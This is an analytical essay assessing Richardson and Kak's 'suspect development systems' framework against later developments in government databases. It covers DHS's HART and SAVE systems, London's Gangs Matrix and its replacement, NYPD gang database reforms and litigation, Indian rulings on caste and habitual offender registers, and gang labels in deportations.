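The second forecast concerns the Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology system (HART), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is building to replace IDENT, its old biometric database. Designers intended HART to hold fingerprints, faces, irises and possibly voices, along with "derogatory information" such as warrants and immigration violations. Richardson and Kak worried mainly that responsibility for the data was divided. The office in charge considered itself the owner only of the numbers that link the records, and left each partner agency responsible for the accuracy of the data it entered. DHS had also exempted the system from the accuracy requirements of the Privacy Act. Someone wrongly arrested because of an inaccurate record might therefore find that no agency was required to correct it.

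The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found a similar weakness. According to GAO's *Biometric Identity System* (2023), DHS had fully met only five of twelve selected privacy requirements. Its privacy assessment did not fully describe whose data HART would hold or who would receive it, and DHS had no assurance that partners would delete records when they should. GAO made nine recommendations and still listed all nine as open in 2026, though most of its notes on DHS's progress date from 2024.

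HART is so late that no one has had a chance to observe the harm itself. In 2016 DHS planned to spend $4.7 billion on four stages and have the system working by December 2018. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the cost of the first stage alone at $2.9 billion, including upkeep, and gives September 2026 as its deadline. HART had met none of the four performance targets for that stage. On October 12, Kimery's *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes* (2026) reported that the deadline had passed with DHS still describing IDENT as its current system. Richardson and Kak had doubted the schedule, citing an earlier GAO report.

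Meanwhile, the old database, IDENT, kept growing. It held more than 300 million biometric profiles by August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's biometric power shift raises oversight concerns*, and immigration police were among its users. A forecast focused on the new system can leave out how officials already use the old one.

SAVE is a forty-year-old federal system built to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 DHS linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. The government says the new version has verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,300. The system has mistakenly flagged some eligible voters, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), so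 the number of flags is not a count of noncitizens.

A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating the Privacy Act and two other laws. In September the Supreme Court let the government use it again while the case continues. The majority said the block was preventing individual checks that the law allows before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, warned that states might cancel the registrations of recently naturalized citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting. The ruling also lets officials use SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in each state, which brings the United States closer to the kind of register that Richardson and Kak examined in India.

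Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* that records from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) show plans to move enriched election data into ELITE, an enforcement system made by Palantir.

Richardson and Kak did not predict any of this, and their article does not discuss SAVE. Their questions about linked records and weak oversight would have been worth asking in 2025, before DHS made the change. But their conclusions are hard to prove wrong as forecasts, because Richardson and Kak give no dates or probabilities and do not say what result would count against them. The framework seems more useful for deciding where an auditor should look than for predicting which system will cause harm.

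### Can one category hold a gang list and a universal ID?

A gang list is meant to pick out a few people, while a universal ID system is meant to include everyone. Richardson and Kak argue that both can keep people from full participation in society, the first by listing them and the second by leaving them out. They acknowledge the "tactical benefits" of using one name for both. Doing so challenges the claim that a system is inclusive just because it is universal, and connects campaigns in India and Kenya with the Western debate about AI, which has given biometric ID little attention.

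The case for digital ID deserves more space than Richardson and Kak give it. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of who they are, which can prevent them from opening a bank account or claiming a benefit. The World Bank and other development organizations promote ID systems to remedy this and to stop officials from stealing benefits by inventing recipients. Richardson and Kak treat talk of these "ghost beneficiaries" mainly as rhetoric that makes claimants look undeserving. But in such cases an official or a shopkeeper is often stealing from the claimants.

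The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested how biometric identification affected theft and access to benefits in large randomized trials. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric smartcards sped up payments from a public work program and reduced theft. The state kept paying people who did not have a card, and there was no sign that people lost access. In Jharkhand, the state required Aadhaar checks to receive subsidized food. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and recipients who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

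The two trials suggest that the suspect development system is the rule that denies food to anyone who fails a check, rather than the ID database behind it. Richardson and Kak's definition allows this reading, but they usually apply the label to the whole system. The distinction affects what reformers should ask for. Deleting a gang list would help the people on it, who generally want to get off it, but deleting Aadhaar would not restore anyone's rations unless the state also accepted some other proof of identity. The state could accept other proof without deleting the database.

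## What the authors recommend and how such remedies have fared

Richardson and Kak make recommendations only in the last few pages of the article. They suggest questions for officials and places where reformers could intervene, but they offer no model statute and no threshold at which a government should abolish a database. The draft won the Reidenberg-Kerr Award, for the best paper by scholars without tenure, at the 2021 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, as Richardson and Kak note in *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*. By July 2026 readers had downloaded *Suspect Development Systems* 450 times from SSRN, a repository for research papers, a modest number that excludes anyone who read the free version on the journal's website.

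### Before anyone builds a database

Richardson and Kak recommend that officials first ask whether a database suits the problem at all, and they think it often doesn't. Their main argument about policing is that people who expect the police to watch them are less willing to report crimes or help investigators, so a list meant to make a neighborhood safer can make it less safe.

Police forces rarely have good evidence that their lists work. The Metropolitan Police defended the Gangs Matrix with figures on 7,000 people who had been on it. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before they were listed, fell sharply while they were on the list, and kept falling, more slowly, after they came off. The force concluded that the Matrix was "key in reducing risk". But officers tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, so it would probably have fallen anyway, and some of them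 were presumably in prison. Measuring the Matrix's effect would require comparing them with similar people who were never listed.

If a database still seems worthwhile, Richardson and Kak want officials to assess it before they buy or build it. They argue that algorithmic impact assessments usually come too late. New York's police, for example, had used a gang database since at least 2013 but first published an "impact and use policy" for it in 2021, after a city law forced them to. Canada's federal government, by contrast, requires its departments to complete an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into service.

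Richardson and Kak also want assessors to examine more than the software, and they cite bail in California as an example. Pretrial risk assessments use facts such as a defendant's record to estimate how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with these tools. According to Richardson and Kak, only one tool met the bill's validation rules, and it came from a philanthropy, Arnold Ventures. A review of accuracy alone could have missed that the state was about to depend on one supplier.

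The example is weaker than it looks because Richardson and Kak rely on a letter from June 2017, and legislators rewrote much of the bill before it became law more than a year later. Arnold Ventures also gives the tool away, so the example shows dependence but not the private profit that Richardson and Kak ask about in their framework. Voters rejected the law in November 2020, so California never found out how it would work.

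### Bringing databases under AI law

Richardson and Kak propose widening AI laws and impact assessments to cover databases, the recommendation closest to the article's main argument. They claim that legal definitions of AI leave databases out. The European Union's AI Act is a fair test of that claim because it was passed in 2024, after they wrote the article.

They were right. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that exclude basic data processing, including database software that sorts or filters records by fixed criteria, from the definition.

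A gang list typed in by officers would therefore fall outside the Act. If London had still been in the EU, the Gangs Matrix would probably have fallen outside the Act too, even with its harm scores, provided police officers chose the weights themselves. Chicago's predictive model would probably have counted as AI, because researchers derived it statistically from past cases. The Act would then treat Chicago's risk score and gang list differently, although some of the city's officers could not tell the two systems apart.

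Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it does not stop an officer from writing the same prediction on a card. Public bodies will also have to assess how high-risk AI systems, including several used by police, affect people's rights before first using them. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules for police uses to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

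One argument for leaving databases out of AI rules is that if every government spreadsheet needed an impact assessment, officials would probably produce thousands of perfunctory ones. Another is that Europe already regulates databases in other ways. A 2016 EU directive on police data requires forces to separate data on suspects from data on victims as far as possible, and facts from officers' personal assessments. Those two rules don't mention AI, but they address some of the worst faults of the Gangs Matrix.

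Richardson and Kak argue that the common saying that technology outpaces the law is true only if one takes a narrow view of which laws are relevant. New York's 2020 disclosure law supports their argument. It applies to surveillance technology, and the police published a policy for the gang database under it without anyone having to decide whether the database was AI. Legislators who want to regulate these systems might do better to copy that approach than to stretch the definition of AI.

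### Transparency, social policy and bans

Richardson and Kak treat transparency as a way to diagnose a problem rather than cure it. They cite Argentina, which put a national database of outstanding arrest warrants online. In 2020 Human Rights Watch reported that the database had included at least 166 children. Anyone could look up the children's names, and in Buenos Aires the records also fed a facial recognition system. But this example shows the danger of publishing the names on a list, whereas campaigners for transparency usually want the rules for compiling it to be published.

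Their second, more relevant example is the set of draft policies that New York's police published for their surveillance technologies in 2021. Richardson and Kak found that these used boilerplate to describe how each technology was used and whom it might affect. The city's inspector general for the police later asked the department to name the outside agencies that could receive gang data. The department agreed, but its next policy did not name them. It revised the policy again in February 2026 to comply with a newer city law, according to the NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026).

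The 2021 disclosure was still useful because it included the criteria for adding people to the gang database, and those criteria became central to a lawsuit against the city. This fits the idea that transparency can help diagnose problems, provided someone has the money and legal standing to act on what is disclosed.

Richardson and Kak also want reformers to change the social policies that lead to these databases. They cite a 2021 New York City report on new ways of measuring safety in Black and Brown neighborhoods. But they don't say which policies should change first, so this recommendation is little help to an official who has to decide this year whether to renew a gang list.

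Richardson and Kak also say little about bans. They hope that the international debate about prohibiting facial recognition and autonomous weapons will extend to suspect development systems, with local rules designed around the people harmed. But they set no threshold for abolition, so two officials could agree about all fifteen features of a database and still disagree about whether to close it.

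### London: a settlement and a replacement

London has gone furthest with reform among the three places where its results are easiest to follow. In January 2021 the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST, with help from the human rights organization Liberty, challenged the Gangs Matrix in court. The article's draft is dated five months later, so it cannot have prompted the case. The police settled in November 2022, days before the hearing, so no judge ruled on the Matrix.

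Ffrench and Whitfield (2024) set out the terms in *Escaping the Matrix*. The police conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private life, partly because it had no clear, published and enforceable policies until October 31, 2022, ten years after its launch. They did not admit racial discrimination. They removed thousands of people from the Matrix and had to tell partner agencies about the removals. They also gave up their blanket refusal to confirm or deny that someone was on the list, but could still refuse in particular cases, such as to protect an informant.

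The duty to tell other agencies was probably the most valuable term, because a landlord or college with an old copy of the list would otherwise keep treating the people on it as gang members.

The police stopped using the Matrix altogether on February 13, 2024. They first planned to delete the data within three months, but campaigners objected and won a delay until February 2025. People on the Matrix needed the records to find out who had received their names and to claim compensation. People who demand that a government abolish a database should probably also demand that it notify those listed before deleting their records.

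The replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by the seriousness of their offenses. *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals*, by the Metropolitan Police, describes its methods as "academically tested". It is smaller than its predecessor, with 1,413 people in March 2024. Ffrench and Whitfield report that the police do not share it with partner agencies, and they call its criteria more systematic and its listings time-limited. These changes address several of the legal and organizational features that Richardson and Kak criticized.

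The racial disparity has narrowed but persists. About 79 percent of the people on the Matrix were Black, compared with 67 percent on the new list in May 2024. About 13.5 percent of the city's residents are Black. Ffrench and Whitfield consider the new tool racially discriminatory. The percentages alone can't establish that, since they don't show how many people in each group commit serious violence. But a score based on offenses will reproduce any bias in whom the police investigate. Ffrench and Whitfield write that the force has neither explained the gap nor proposed how to address it.

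### New York: reform under pressure

New York's police department has kept its Criminal Group Database but tightened the rules for adding people. Until 2023, officers could add someone who met two criteria from a list that included tattoos, wearing a gang's colors, frequent presence at a "known criminal group location" and "other". After a critical review by the inspector general that year, the department stopped adding people this way. An official told the city council that it was "now much harder" to add someone, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent changes and improvements to the criminal group database policies* (2025).

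Adding someone is harder, but the remaining criteria are still loose. Police can add a person who admits membership or whom two "independent and reliable" sources identify as a member. The language or symbols in a social media post can count as an admission. Under the wording the department published in 2021 and has kept in substance, even "Happy birthday gang" would have been enough.

The inspector general checked a sample of 531 people on the database and reported the results in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025). Officers generally gave better reasons than before, but a few had named themselves as one of the two independent sources, and other sources offered only stock phrases. The department had promised to notify the parents of listed minors within 60 days but had completed none of these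 notifications. Of the 59 minors in the sample, 48 had waited between six months and five years too long for a review of their listing. The police blamed the delays on a contractor's coding error.

The NYPD's database shrank from 16,141 people in December 2022 to 8,563 in October 2025, a fall of 47 percent. Outside pressure had some effect, and in January 2026 the NYPD (2026) accepted all thirteen of the inspector general's new recommendations. None requires the police to notify adults that they are listed, or to tell other agencies when they remove a name, as London's police had to do. Most people on the list are still young Black and Hispanic men.

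Accounts differ on whether being listed harms people. The inspector general's 2023 review found no "evidence of harm" to those listed, according to the news report *Probe of NYPD gang database finds no evidence of harm*. Three Black men who sued the city in April 2025 describe considerable harm. One says police held him for about five hours over jaywalking and questioned him about unrelated matters. Another says he left for North Carolina after a relative saw his picture on a board outside a police station.

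A federal judge let most of their case continue. In *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Cogan (2025) rejected the city's argument that future harm was too speculative for the men to seek an order closing the database. Two of them reported repeated stops, and he found it plausible that these would continue as long as they were in the database. American courts rarely consider the listing itself, so this is an advance for people on gang lists. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and he has not decided whether the database is lawful.

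He also refused, for now, to let the men represent everyone on the list, saying he needed more evidence. He would not let them stay anonymous, so they had to publicly attach their names to the secret label they were contesting. They filed a new complaint in January 2026, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence that spring, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Plaintiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York*.

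A bill introduced in January 2026 to abolish the database has stalled in committee, although its 26 sponsors are enough to pass it in the 51-member city council, according to Intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 460* (2026). The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, in *Mamdani's Base Bent On Throwing 'Racist' Police Anti-Gang Tactic In Dustbin*, reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had moved from supporting abolition to discussing reform with the police. The bill would also forbid a successor database, which is sensible because London replaced its list and Chicago tried to.

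### India: rulings against the category

Indian courts have come closest to the structural reform that Richardson and Kak favor, because they have addressed the idea that some communities are criminal by nature. The journalist Sukanya Shantha reported on caste discrimination in prisons and then challenged it in the Supreme Court. In October 2024, the court ruled in *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India*, striking down prison rules that assigned work and housing by caste. It also ordered prisons to delete caste from their registers.

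The court also held that prison manuals may use the term "habitual offender" only as state legislatures define it, and declared the manuals' other definitions unconstitutional. That removed rules such as Madhya Pradesh's on former criminal tribes. The judges doubted whether India needed habitual offender laws, but left them in force and asked the states to review them. Police can therefore still rely on those laws to open history sheets.

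Five months earlier, the Supreme Court had dealt with the registers directly, in a case that the Delhi politician Amanatullah Khan brought over his own history sheet. It warned police against "mechanical" entries on innocent people from disadvantaged communities and called for senior officers to audit the files periodically. The Madras High Court had used the same word in 2008. The Supreme Court had to repeat the warning sixteen years later, which suggests that rulings on individual files do little to change police practice. Audits could do more, but the court left them to the police.

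### Gang labels and deportation

The consequences of a gang label in the United States have become much more severe since 2025. In March 2025 the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to send more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador as alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua. It deported about a hundred more people on the same flights under ordinary immigration law. Officials used a checklist on which eight points marked someone as a member. Tattoos that they linked to the gang counted for four points, and clothing or insignia for another four. Officials were supposed to consult a supervisor and a lawyer if all the points came from symbols and associations. The checklist needs no software, and it relies on much the same signs as the Phoenix gang cards.

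Local police labels can influence these decisions. In 2019 police in Maryland recorded Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran immigrant, as a member of the gang MS-13, citing an informant, a Chicago Bulls cap and a hooded sweatshirt. He denied it, and an immigration judge later barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador. The government sent him there anyway in March 2025, in what it called an administrative error, and then cited the gang allegation to justify keeping him out.

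The plaintiffs in New York allege that the city's police share gang labels with ICE, a claim the court has not yet tested. Althea Stevens, who sponsors the abolition bill, cited deportations of people misidentified as gang members in a statement released by the G.A.N.G.S. Coalition (2025). If the police do share labels, the recent cuts to New York's list may have come too late for some of the people removed, because immigration officers could already have their labels.
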